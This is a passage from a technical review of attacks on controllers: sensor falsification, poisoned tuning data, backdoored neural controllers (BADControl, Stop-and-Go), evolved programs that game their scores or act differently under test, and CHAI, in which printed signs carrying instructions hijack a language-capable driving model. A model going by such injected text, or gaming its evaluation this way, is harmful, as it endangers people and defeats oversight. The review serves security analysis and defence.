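Controllers can do much better than this guarantee. The smoothed humanoid controller scored 6,624 without an attack and kept 92% of that under the strongest one. An attack cut the score of a controller that balances a pole on a cart from 1,000 to 92, while a smoothed version kept the full 1,000. Smoothing was less effective for the hopper, which still lost 60% of its score.

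The controllers in the robot experiments received new readings throughout each run and could correct their course, so the results contradict the general claim that feedback removes small errors. The pole is a particularly useful case because its controller receives few readings, which should limit an attacker's advantage over random errors. However, the errors in its readings could be as large as 0.3, four times the limit for the hopper.

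Filters remove errors that change quickly, but not steady ones. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, controllers with a memory of past readings resisted attacks better, perhaps because a false reading has less effect when it conflicts with earlier ones. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller for cooling valves in buildings that provably limits how much any single corrupt reading can influence its forecasts. This helps protect against a brief fault, but an attacker may falsify the readings at every step.

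It is unclear whether a conventional controller would handle false readings better. Chung and Zhang write that conventional voltage control is vulnerable to planned attacks, but they did not test it. The robot and F-16 experiments didn't include a conventional controller either. Tiwari's attack on cruise control and the CONFUSENSE attacks on drones show that conventional control can also fail, but the machines and limits were different, so the results are not comparable. A fair test would run both controllers on the same process with the same limit on the errors. It would also search for the worst errors against each controller separately, because errors chosen to exploit a flaw in the neural controller might barely affect the conventional one.

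## Are fuzzy controllers easier or harder to mislead?

A fuzzy controller can be easier to mislead than a simple proportional controller in some conditions and harder in others, even if both respond equally strongly on average. This comes from how it blends its rules, as a toy heater with just three rules can show.

### A heater with three rules

Let e be the set temperature minus the thermometer reading, in degrees Celsius, so that e is positive when the room seems too cold. Three triangular fuzzy sets cover the range of e. "Too warm" peaks at e = −4, "about right" at 0 and "too cold" at +4, and membership in each set falls linearly to zero at the neighbouring peak. The rules set power to 0% when the room is too warm, 30% when it is about right and 100% when it is too cold.

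At e = 1, the room is 0.75 "about right" and 0.25 "too cold", so the controller sets the power to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100 = 47.5%. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too warm, the controller's input becomes e = −1 and it sets the power to 22.5%.

A proportional controller that sets power to (50 + 12.5e)% also goes from 0% to 100% between e = −4 and e = 4. The table shows how much the same false reading cuts the power under each controller.

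| True e | Fuzzy power, accurate reading | Fuzzy power, reading 2°C too warm | Cut in fuzzy power | Cut in proportional power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | 47.5% | 35 points | 25 points |
| 1 | 47.5% | 22.5% | 25 points | 25 points |
| −1 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 15 points | 25 points |

The fuzzy controller's steepness between two peaks is the difference between the two rules' outputs divided by the distance between the peaks. On the cold side it is (100 − 30)/4, or 17.5 points per degree, and on the warm side it is 7.5. These are the controller's local Lipschitz constants, and anyone can calculate them from the rules. If a designer moved the "too cold" peak from +4 to +1 to get a faster response, the cold side would become four times as steep.

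The room's temperature depends on the whole control loop. Suppose the room needs 30% power to stay at the set temperature and another 2.5 points for each degree above it. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too warm, the fuzzy controller lets the room settle 1.5 degrees below the target. If it reads 2 degrees too cold, the room settles 1.75 degrees above the target. Under the proportional controller, either error moves the room 1.67 degrees from where it usually settles. The fuzzy controller therefore does slightly better when the thermometer reads too warm and slightly worse when it reads too cold.

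With integral action, either controller would leave the room the full 2 degrees off target, for the same reason as in the chemical tank, so fuzzy logic is not the cause of that harm.

### What one altered number can do

An attacker who can edit the stored rules doesn't need to falsify any readings. Changing the middle output from 30 to 60 doubles the power at e = 0, and the room settles about 1.7 degrees too warm even though the thermometer reads correctly. Because the reading is correct, integral action would eventually cancel this error. The edit also makes the controller's response steeper on the warm side than on the cold side, so an earlier analysis of its weak spots would no longer apply.

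Conventional controllers have the same kind of weakness. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an attacker who has already broken into the inverters that connect solar panels or batteries to a power grid. Each inverter changes its power in proportion to the grid's frequency deviation, and the attacker alters that proportion to make a disturbance worse. The attacker changes only one inverter at a time to avoid being noticed.

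Tampering is easier to hide in a fuzzy rule base than in a proportional formula. Suppose someone changes the heater's "too cold" output from 100 to 40. The controller behaves as before whenever the room is at or above its target, so a test in mild weather would find nothing. On a freezing morning, the heater would give 40% power when it should give 100%. Changing either number in the proportional formula, by contrast, alters the response at almost every temperature.

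### Readable rules help both sides

An attacker with a copy of the three rules can plan an attack using the same arithmetic an engineer uses to check the heater. Without touching the heater, they can work out that a false reading has the most effect when the room is cold, and that raising e above 4 has no further effect because the power is already at its maximum. With a neural controller, even an attacker who has all the weights usually needs a computer search to find the equivalent facts.

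Rules that combine several readings can also be vulnerable to an attacker who falsifies only one. Fuzzy controllers often calculate "and" by taking the smaller of the two memberships. Suppose a boiler has the rule "if the temperature is high and the pressure is high, cut the fuel", and the memberships are 0.9 and 0.8, so the rule applies to a degree of 0.8. If an attacker makes the pressure look normal, its membership drops to zero and the rule stops applying, however hot the boiler is. A controller that adds the two signals would still respond to the temperature. "Or" usually takes the larger membership, so a single false reading is enough to trigger an "or" rule.

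Keeping the rules secret would not stop an attacker who buys the same product, and the operator would lose one of the main advantages of fuzzy control, that a person can check the logic.

### Few inputs and bounded outputs

Fuzzy controllers usually have few inputs because the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three sets per input, covering every combination takes 27 rules for three inputs and 59,049 for ten. By the square-root rule for linear classifiers, an attacker gains little over random noise with only three inputs.

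A small number of inputs also makes thorough testing possible. Three inputs with 100 values each give a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, and the rules show how steep the response can be between the tested points. Nobody can do this for a controller that steers by camera. But each sensor matters more when there are only three, and there may be no other reading that would reveal a false one.

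The heater's power is also bounded between 0% and 100% because it is a weighted average of 0, 30 and 100, so even a thermometer reading of 500 degrees can't push it outside that range. This gives limited protection, because 0% power for a week in winter can burst the pipes.

The bound can disappear in the more general form of Takagi-Sugeno inference, where each rule's conclusion is a formula. If wᵢ is the degree to which rule i applies and fᵢ(e) is its formula, the command is

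u = (w₁f₁(e) + w₂f₂(e) + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In the toy heater, the formulas are the constants 0, 30 and 100. If the middle one were 30 + 5e, a false reading would change both the weights and the result of the formula. Just above e = 0, the steepness would rise from 17.5 to 22.5 points per degree. Formulas can also give commands of any size unless the designer adds a limit.

*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) compares two fuzzy controllers for a drone that follows a target. Both use the same three inputs and the same rule conditions, but one has fuzzy conclusions in Mamdani's style and the other has formulas fitted to data. The fitted version calculated the turning angle more accurately, while the Mamdani version turned to the correct side slightly more consistently. The comparison used ordinary test data, so it doesn't show which controller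 would be harder to mislead.

### What the stability proofs cover

The most technical argument for fuzzy control is that engineers can often prove a Takagi-Sugeno loop stable, meaning that the process returns to its target after a disturbance. Lee and Kim (2023), in *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems*, set out the standard method. They describe the process, with its controller, as a blend of linear systems:

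dx/dt = α₁(x)A₁x + α₂(x)A₂x + …

Here x lists the deviations from the target, each matrix Aᵢ describes one linear system, and the weights αᵢ are memberships that add up to 1. The engineer looks for a single matrix P such that V = xᵀPx is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases over time under each linear system. V then also decreases under any blend of the systems, so the process returns to its target, like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. Efficient software exists for finding P.

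The method is conservative, so it can fail to find a P for a stable loop. Its guarantees apply only within the range of conditions that the model covers, and only if the process starts from a point where V's "bowl" fits inside that range. More importantly for security, the equation has no term for a false reading.

The chemical tank, where deviations grow by 10% per step without control, illustrates this omission. Suppose a fuzzy controller blends two rules, one that removes 0.6 units of heat per degree shown on the thermometer and one that removes 0.2. With an accurate thermometer, the deviation shrinks to 0.5 times its size at each step under the strong rule and to 0.9 times under the weak one. Any blend of the two also shrinks it, so the loop is stable. If the thermometer always reads one degree too high, the proof of stability still holds, but the tank settles 1.2 degrees below its target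 under the strong rule, as before, and 2 degrees below under the weak one.

If the process in this tank starts on target, no sequence of one-degree sensor errors can push it more than 2 degrees away. Deriving this limit takes one more line of algebra, but the equations must first include the sensor error.

Some proofs do include disturbances. Ganji and Pourgholi (2024), in *An LMI-based Robust Fuzzy Controller for Blood Glucose Regulation*, designed a Takagi-Sugeno insulin controller and tested it in simulation. They sought a limit, γ, on the size of the glucose response relative to the size of the disturbance. Such a limit is meant to hold for the worst possible disturbance, not only for random ones, so it is close to adversarial robustness. But the disturbance in their equations is the glucose from a meal, and they assume that the controller knows the true glucose level and two insulin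 quantities that a glucose sensor doesn't measure.

Protection against meals can conflict with protection against false readings. When Ganji and Pourgholi raised the maximum insulin flow from 6 to 25 in the model's units, γ for one of the two rules fell from 36.3 to 13.9, so meals should disturb the patient less. But the controller's direct response to glucose became 13 to 15 times as strong, so a false glucose reading would change the dose much more, up to the pump's limit. This last effect is inferred from their published settings, as they did not simulate false readings.

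Ganji and Pourgholi's proof has other gaps. Their model covers glucose from 60 to 120 mg/dl, although their paper gives the normal range as 70 to 180. At 150 mg/dl, the formulas for the two weights give −0.5 and 1.5, but the theory requires weights between 0 and 1. The proof also uses a different P for each rule and treats the weights as constant when calculating how V changes, although they vary with glucose. Lee and Kim's version of this calculation has an extra term for the changing weights, so Ganji and Pourgholi's printed proof looks incomplete.

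*Quantized Dissipative Uncertain Model for Fractional T_S Fuzzy systems with Time_Varying Delays* (2025) tests a controller's robustness with white Gaussian noise, on the grounds that signals pick up similar noise on a communication channel. This is a reasonable test of robustness to channel noise, but not to an attacker. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) instead assumes that the attacker controls some of the sensors and actuators, and looks for a way to estimate the true state despite the attack.

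A good model of the process can also help the attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) gives conditions under which an attacker can mislead a control loop without being noticed. In one version of the attack, the attacker estimates the state from past measurements and uses a model of the system to calculate a consistent series of false readings. The analysis covers nonlinear control in general rather than fuzzy controllers specifically, but a Takagi-Sugeno design includes a model that could serve this purpose. An attacker who steals the design files gets that model along with the controller.

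### Direct attacks on fuzzy systems

Published attacks on the rules or memberships of a fuzzy controller seem to be very rare. This is weak evidence of safety, since it may only mean that few people have tried. The clearest direct attack on a fuzzy system targets a classifier.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a classifier that learns from a stream of examples, using each one only once. Fuzzy ARTMAP stores categories that are roughly boxes in the space of possible inputs. It gives a new image the label of the category that fits best, measuring the fit with the fuzzy "and" described above.

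A white-box attack usually follows the slope of the model's output to find a damaging change to the input. That works badly here because the output jumps when one category overtakes another. Cairns and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth approximation in the attacker's calculations and left the classifier unchanged. Their attacks succeeded 89–100% of the time against ordinarily trained models on four sets of small images, three of handwritten characters and one of clothing. The limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 5% to 35% of its full range, and a person would easily notice the larger changes.

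One kind of defensive training seemed to protect the classifier against attacks designed on a different model, but failed against the attack designed for Fuzzy ARTMAP. A fuzzy system can therefore look robust merely because the tester used the wrong attack.

The study also complicates the case for readable systems. Fuzzy ARTMAP scores how well an input matches its category, and an operator might reject inputs with low scores. After some kinds of defensive training, however, manipulated images could score higher than clean ones, so a score that was easy to read could still mislead the operator. The boxes were more useful, because they showed Cairns and colleagues that categories with different labels had begun to overlap during training.

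### Fuzzy layers in image networks

Shankar and colleagues tested whether fuzzy rules make a neural network more robust. They replaced the final decision layers of three image-recognition networks with an ANFIS of 20 rules. The table shows the accuracy of two of the networks under a white-box attack of medium strength.

| Images | ResNet18 | ResNet18 with ANFIS | VGG | VGG with ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
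| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 15.7% | 19.4% | 17.6% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 26.6% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 7.9% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

The fuzzy rules helped ResNet18 on the two simpler sets, made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt it on CIFAR-100. VGG did slightly worse with them on three of the four sets. The third and simplest network gained the most under this attack, with its accuracy on clothing rising from 34.4% to 40.6% when the changes were smaller. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the network. They report one figure for each case, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful.

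The attack was probably too weak. Digit classifiers without special training usually lose nearly all their accuracy under a strong attack of this size, yet VGG kept 98.7%. Each step of the attack covered only 1/35 of the permitted change, and Shankar and colleagues do not give the number of steps. On the digits, a black-box attack that tried random changes did more damage than the white-box attack to every network at every strength. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one if it makes good use of its extra information about the network. Cairns and colleagues ran a similar check on their own experiments for this reason. Shankar and colleagues leave attacks designed for the fuzzy layers to future work.

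Even a stronger version of this experiment would reveal little about control. The digit images have 784 pixels and the CIFAR images have 3,072 values, while a typical fuzzy controller takes two or three readings. The attacked image also passes through many ordinary neural layers before it reaches the rules. In ResNet18, the rules receive 512 features computed by those layers, so the attacker may do most of the damage before the rules are applied. A classifier also lacks a controller's feedback loop.

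Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, reported that networks whose design borrowed ideas from fuzzy logic were more resistant to adversarial examples. This experiment also used digits and small photographs, so the same reservations apply.

### Fuzzy control as a defence

Many papers that mention both fuzzy systems and attacks use the fuzzy part as protection. *Security control of T-S fuzzy systems with adaptive event-triggered and hybrid attacks* (2025) designs control for Takagi-Sugeno systems that face false data and blocked communications. *Predefined-time adaptive fuzzy control for nonlinear cyber-physical systems* (2025) applies adaptive fuzzy control to a process whose sensors and actuators are under attack. The word "adversarial" can also be misleading. In *A novel adversarial deep TSK fuzzy classifier with its inverse-free fast training*, it refers to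 manipulated examples that help train the classifier.

Papers of this kind examine whether a control loop can survive an attack of a given form, but they do not usually search a particular rule base for the reading that would do the most harm. Their results depend heavily on the form they assume. For example, *Resilient control of networked switched systems subject to deception attack* (2024), which is about mode-switching controllers, not fuzzy ones, assumes that the false signals stay within a known limit and that attacks arrive at random, as if by the toss of a weighted coin. The limit is often realistic, but random timing is harder to justify, because an attacker who knew the toy heater's rules would wait for a cold morning.

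## How can learning and evolutionary search be corrupted?

If a controller's settings come from plant data, an attacker who changes that data before the controller is running can change how it behaves for as long as it stays in use. This is called a poisoning attack, and it works on a plain PID controller as well as on a neural network, provided that engineers tune both from data.

The chemical tank shows how a false record becomes a bad setting. Suppose one unit of heat warms the tank by b degrees by the next step, and the controller responds with strength k:

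x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), where u(t) = −k·x(t)

An engineer wants the controller to remove any deviation in a single step, which requires k = 1.1/b. In the real tank b is 1, so k should be 1.1, but the engineer doesn't know b and has to estimate it from a log of past temperatures and commands. If an attacker has altered the log so that each unit of heat seems to warm the tank by only 0.55 degrees, the engineer calculates k = 2.0. Using that value on the real tank causes the slow, swinging recovery described earlier, in which a deviation of one degree becomes −0.9 degrees, then 0.81.

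Checking the result against more of the same log would not help if the attacker altered the whole log consistently, because the altered data would imply that the deviation disappears in one step, as the engineer wanted. Only a fresh measurement from the tank would contradict this.

### Training once, retraining and re-optimising

What an attacker must do depends on how often the controller's settings change. In all the experiments described below, the fault was planted before the controller went into use, so the points about repeated tuning are inferences that these experiments did not test.

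If a controller is trained only once, the attacker has to alter the data before the engineers use it, but never needs access again. The fault then lasts as long as the controller does, which can be years. The ENEOS model at Yokkaichi, for example, has run for more than four. But investigators have a fixed set of data to compare with other records.

Continual retraining lets an attacker corrupt more updates, but each update has less effect. Suppose the tank's controller moves its estimate of b a tenth of the way towards each day's measurement, and the attacker makes every measurement 0.55. After 30 days the estimate has fallen from 1 to 0.57 and k has risen from 1.1 to 1.93, although k never rose by as much as 5% in a day. If the attacker then stops, correct measurements bring the estimate back above 0.95 within three weeks. The proposed attack on the greenhouse network that tunes PID gains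 relies on the same kind of slow change.

Periodic re-optimisation falls between the two. If engineers rerun the tuning every three months on the latest three months of data, an attacker has to falsify only those three months of data, and the bad setting stays until the next run. The setting changes in one jump, which is easier to see than a daily drift, but people expect settings to change after a re-optimisation. The next run removes the old fault only if engineers replace the old records instead of adding new ones to them.

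### How a corrupted controller passes its tests

A backdoored controller is only useful to an attacker if it works normally when the backdoor is inactive, because otherwise nobody would install it. The tank with k = 2.0 nearly meets this condition. If a steady disturbance adds one degree per step, the tank settles one degree from its target under the correct controller and 0.53 degrees from it under the corrupted one. The corrupted controller would therefore do better in an acceptance test with a steady load.

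Now suppose the disturbance alternates, adding one degree at one step and removing one at the next. Under the correct controller the tank still strays by only one degree. Under the corrupted one, each push arrives just as the tank is swinging the same way, and the swings build up to 10 degrees. Someone who can produce this rhythm can trigger the failure at will. (The toy would not fool a careful engineer, since a single brief push also makes the tank swing visibly. A controller with several settings gives the attacker more room to hide.)

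A neural network has far more capacity to hide a backdoor. It has enough weights to fit both thousands of normal training examples and a few that pair the trigger with a harmful command, so its normal performance hardly changes. Tests under normal conditions measure only that performance, and random tests are as unlikely to hit the trigger as to hit a narrow steep region.

Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to discover by accident. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes backdoors in driving programs that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The triggers are movements of other vehicles, and the training data also includes similar movements that should not set off the backdoor. A tester who happened to come close to a trigger would therefore be more likely to see normal driving.

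### Poisoned recordings for cruise control and lane keeping

In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in two conventional controllers, the PID controller and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). An LQR multiplies several measured deviations by fixed gains, which designers choose to balance accuracy against control effort. The study's tuning methods calculate both controllers' settings directly from recorded commands and measurements.

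The attacker changes some of these recordings before the tuning. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attacker could do this through the data loggers of a manufacturer's test vehicles or through an outside supplier of data. The attacker must also have a model of the vehicle and know the tuning method. The attacker looks for small changes that leave the controller stable but make the loop amplify one frequency as much as possible. The largest amplification at any frequency, called the H∞ norm, is 1 in the tank with the correct controller and 10 with the corrupted one.

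The trigger is physical. To attack cruise control, the attacker drives ahead of an ordinary car and repeatedly speeds up and slows down. The ordinary car's cruise control copies this rhythm, which triggers the victim's car behind it. The victim's car then crashes into the ordinary car while the attacker drives on. To attack lane keeping, the attacker places patches on the road that make the victim's measured lane position swing from side to side.

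The table shows the results in a driving simulator.

| Test | PID, poisoned data | LQR, poisoned data | Either, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, gentler manoeuvres: runs with a crash | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Cruise control, harder manoeuvres: runs with a crash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lane keeping: share of the car's width over the line | 62% | 43% | 0% |

The zero for lane keeping is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to bring the unpoisoned car to the line. The same disturbance still pushed the poisoned cars well over it. The attacker didn't have to drive exactly as planned. Moderate random deviations from the planned manoeuvre didn't change the number of crashes, and larger ones reduced it to about 60% of the original number.

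Very small changes to the data can be enough to poison it. In one lane-keeping test, changing a tenth of the data points by at most a thousandth of the largest recorded value raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5. With changes less than half that size, the peak rose only to about 1.1.

The claim that the backdoor is hard to find needs qualification. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres, 30 times on each controller, for a total of more than 15 hours per controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR. But Acero always picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at the next step, while this attack has to let the gap widen before it closes, so a different search might do much better. A control engineer could also look for the backdoor by measuring how the loop responds to oscillations at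 different frequencies. The poisoned LQR cruise controller amplified one frequency about fivefold. The engineer would need fresh measurements, because the falsified log can hide this effect. In the tank, the response calculated from that log has an amplification of 1, which means no amplification.

This attack also worked in a laboratory on two small robot cars, one following the other. When the leading car changed its speed in the chosen rhythm, the follower crashed in half the trials of the mildest manoeuvre and in every trial of the two stronger ones, but never when it had a clean controller. The researchers installed the backdoored controller themselves, so these trials confirm that the trigger works on a physical machine, but not that anyone could get poisoned data past a manufacturer's checks.

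Burbano and colleagues also tested defences built into the tuning process. Penalising large gains reduced the PID lane keeper's peak amplification from 2.5 to 1.5 but did not change the LQR cruise controller's fivefold amplification. For the LQR, they derived a different method that guarantees the amplification stays below a chosen limit, as long as the attacker's changes to the data are no larger than the designer assumed.

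The researchers expect the attack to also work on industrial plants that tune controllers from data, but they did not test this. The trigger would be harder to deliver there, because an attacker outside a closed plant would have to find a way to influence its sensor readings, whereas anyone can drive in front of a car.

### An extra network in a robot

An attacker who can change the finished software doesn't need to poison any data. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) studied a simulated shop robot with two driven wheels. ("Trojan" is another name for a backdoor.) The robot's neural controller had learned to imitate a simple steering formula from about 100,000 recorded steps.

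The attacker adds a second, smaller network through the supply chain or a software update. This network receives the robot's position, direction and destination, and its output multiplies both wheel speeds. The multiplier should stay at 1 until the robot enters a small area near its charging station. It then either drops to 0, so the robot stops short of the charger, or jumps to 10, so the robot lurches forward, depending on the version of the attack. Because robots visit their chargers regularly, the trigger will occur without further action by the attacker, and the failure could look like an ordinary malfunction.

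Younesi and colleagues conclude that the extra network does not affect normal driving. Their results support this well for the stopping version, where the multiplier was off by about 1% on average outside the trigger area. For the speeding version, the average error outside the area was 3.4% of the multiplier's range. If that range is 1 to 10, the wheel speeds were wrong by about 30% on average. Most of this error may come from a few steps near the edge of the area, but an operator might notice it.

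Someone who can insert code into a robot could also cause a crash with a one-line rule. Younesi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a reviewer would find such a rule more easily than a harmless-looking network. That is plausible, but the layer sizes they give imply that the extra network has about 4,600 weights and biases, while the main controller has roughly 100,000. Comparing the installed software with the approved design would therefore expose the extra network, unless the attacker had already corrupted the approved version. All of their tests were simulations.

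### Earlier backdoors in traffic

Several years earlier, *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) had shown that ordinary traffic could act as a trigger. The attack targeted a neural controller that drives a single autonomous car so as to smooth out traffic jams. When people drive around a circular track, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, in which some cars stop completely. In the simulation, one car with the neural controller among 21 vehicles removed these waves in about 50 seconds.

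The attacker retrains the network on a mixture of normal and malicious examples, which requires control over the training or at least its data. Wang and colleagues used 80,000 samples for the normal controller and 800 for the trigger. The trigger is a particular combination of speeds and spacing that the driver ahead can create. In one attack, the car the network controls then brakes and accelerates so that the traffic jam returns. In the other, it speeds up and hits the car in front, whose driver could claim insurance because the car behind usually gets the blame.

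The crash attack worked in all 20 random set-ups. In the same situation, the original controller braked and avoided the collision. Without the trigger, the two controllers performed almost identically, with average rewards of 468.2 and 469.2, and across the experiments the reward never fell by more than 1%. The trigger readings also lay well within the range of the normal data, so a filter for unusual values would have accepted them. These results come only from simple simulations with one or two lanes.

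Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, planted a backdoor in a learned traffic-light controller that normally tries to reduce waiting times for everyone at a junction. After a special driving manoeuvre, the controller considers only the attacker's waiting time. They report that the backdoor has a negligible effect on normal operation.

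Other studies reported high success rates with little access. *Don’t Watch Me* (2022) attacked learned driving, using the behaviour of nearby cars as the trigger. Its attacks succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed normal performance by less than 3.1%. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes an attack on reinforcement learning in general, in which the attacker changes rewards after seeing how an episode (one training trial) turned out. It worked with less than 0.05% of the training data poisoned. Checking one record in a hundred would probably miss most of the poison. However, the attacker needs continuing access to the training process.

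### The score as a point of attack

Evolutionary search keeps the candidates that score best, so an attacker can corrupt it by falsifying only the scores, without changing the algorithm or any candidate.

Suppose an engineer evolves the tank's setting instead of calculating it. The population has three candidates, with strengths of 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0. A simulator starts each one with a deviation of one degree and adds up the size of the deviation at every step until it dies away. The candidate with the lowest total, 1/(1 − |1.1 − bk|), wins. The engineer takes b from the plant log, which the attacker has again altered to give 0.55 instead of 1.

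| Strength k | Total deviation with the true b | Total deviation with the false b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The false data makes the worst candidate, 2.0, score best. The next generation consists of variations on it, and none of them scores better in the falsified simulator, so the search settles on 2.0. The attacker didn't need to know which algorithm the engineer used, only roughly which setting the false data would favour. A swarm optimiser, in which candidates move towards the best-scoring positions found so far, would also settle on 2.0.

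The attacker must choose the bias carefully. If the log showed 0.5 instead of 0.55, the search would move on to a strength of 2.2. The real tank's swings grow at any strength above 2.1, so somebody would probably notice on the first day. If the attacker instead halved every deviation used in the score, all three totals would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

A biased score can also arise by accident. Suppose the engineer tests the candidates on the real tank, but the logger reduces noise by averaging each temperature with the next. With a strength of 2.0, the tank swings back and forth across its target, so the errors nearly cancel in each average. The total falls from 10 to 0.5, the same as for the correct setting of 1.1.

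### What search exploits without an attacker

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) nearly lost an experiment to a small error in the score. He evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit had 100 simple cells and no clock, and each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells' connections and functions. The score was based on the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones.

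A circuit that copies its input to its output should score zero on this test. But Thompson's measuring equipment gave slightly different results for the two tones, so these circuits scored a little above zero. He found that without a correction they became an "inescapable local optimum", which the search could not get past. His two correction factors differ by only about 0.7%.

With the correction in place, the search succeeded after two to three weeks and several thousand generations. The final circuit worked with only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects between neighbouring cells.

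*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the circuit also worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. The score had never rewarded working at other temperatures or on other chips. The circuit would have passed an acceptance test on the same chip in the same room.

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of many such surprises. The one closest to industrial control dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search quickly produced nearly perfect scores. The evolved programs applied so much force that its value became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, although the real force would have been disastrous.

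An attacker would want this result, and Feldt got it from an ordinary programming error. An attacker who could plant a similar error in a simulator would not have to design a dangerous controller, because the search would find one. Feldt was suspicious because the scores were too good for such a hard problem, but a subtler error might produce scores that are good enough to be accepted and still plausible enough to avoid suspicion.

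Candidates sometimes interfere with the scoring. In another of the collected cases, evolved programs earned points for matching correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every program a perfect score. A tuning program that can write to its own reference data has the same weakness, whether a candidate or an intruder alters the data.

The case most relevant to acceptance tests comes from Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He tested each new mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs, so they passed the test but kept getting faster outside it. When Ofria varied the inputs, some still passed by behaving differently from one occasion to the next. He didn't solve the problem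 until he tracked how fast they copied themselves in normal operation.

These stories don't show how often evolutionary search goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. Unintended solutions can also be good. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light. Some did so by spinning, which looked inefficient but handled differences between individual robots better than the textbook method did.

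There is much less evidence on deliberate attacks, and none of the works described here reports one on an evolutionary or swarm optimiser that tunes a physical machine. The accidents show that such a search will exploit an error in its score, and the toy tank shows how an attacker could choose the error, but neither shows how hard this would be on a real plant. An evolved PID controller is also simple to check because it has only three settings. Scoring them again in an independent simulator, or against measurements that the search never used, might reveal that the ranking was false.

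## What has been shown on real vehicles and medical devices?

Researchers have misled the camera software in a few car models on sale, but only for a few functions. The evidence on insulin dosing is weaker because experiments on learned models used stand-ins for a commercial pump's algorithm. There is little sign of anyone outside research deliberately exploiting how a learned controller makes decisions.

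How much an experiment proves depends partly on where it took place. In a simulation, the researcher decides how the camera, the car and the road behave. Laboratory hardware adds real light, sensors and delays. A commercial product also contains the filters, memory and safety checks that the manufacturer built around the model, which outsiders usually can't inspect. A recorded incident is stronger evidence than any of these because it shows that somebody had the means and a reason to attack.

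### Driving programs in simulation

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that sends a car to the wrong destination without causing a crash. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that make it follow a different route. The attacker obeys traffic lights and stop signs so that both cars keep to the rules. In simulation, the victim's car reached the attacker's chosen destination in 34 of 39 cases. The attack worked well against two research driving programs, and the researchers also report success on a physical test platform.

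Different driving programs can respond very differently to the same kind of attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test patches that were each meant to work in many scenes. The patches raised the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one program, DiffusionDrive. Another program, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its score. But it did much worse when the attacker could change the digital image directly, so it was not robust to attacks in general.

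Some newer driving programs can also read text. In an attack called CHAI, the attacker exploits this by holding up a sign with an instruction on it. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that this succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a driving model that processes both images and language. In one case the model selected a left turn while pedestrians were crossing the road. The researchers concluded that a sign could override safety considerations even when the model detected the pedestrians, so better detection would not necessarily help.

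CHAI also made a simulated drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one for an emergency landing in 68.1% of cases. The rate rose to 92% when the drone flew in a closed-loop simulation, so feedback did not correct the error. The attack is sensitive to details. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes a sign that failed in one pair of colours and worked in another. The tests used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

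### Scratched lenses and small research cars

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the camera. A small scratch on the lens or its cover does little until a bright light, such as a headlight, shines through it and leaves a streak in the image. Models that estimate distance from a single camera process the streak as part of the scene. When He and colleagues added simulated streaks to recorded driving images, the models' estimates of the distance to vehicles fell by up to 32% or rose by up to 36%.

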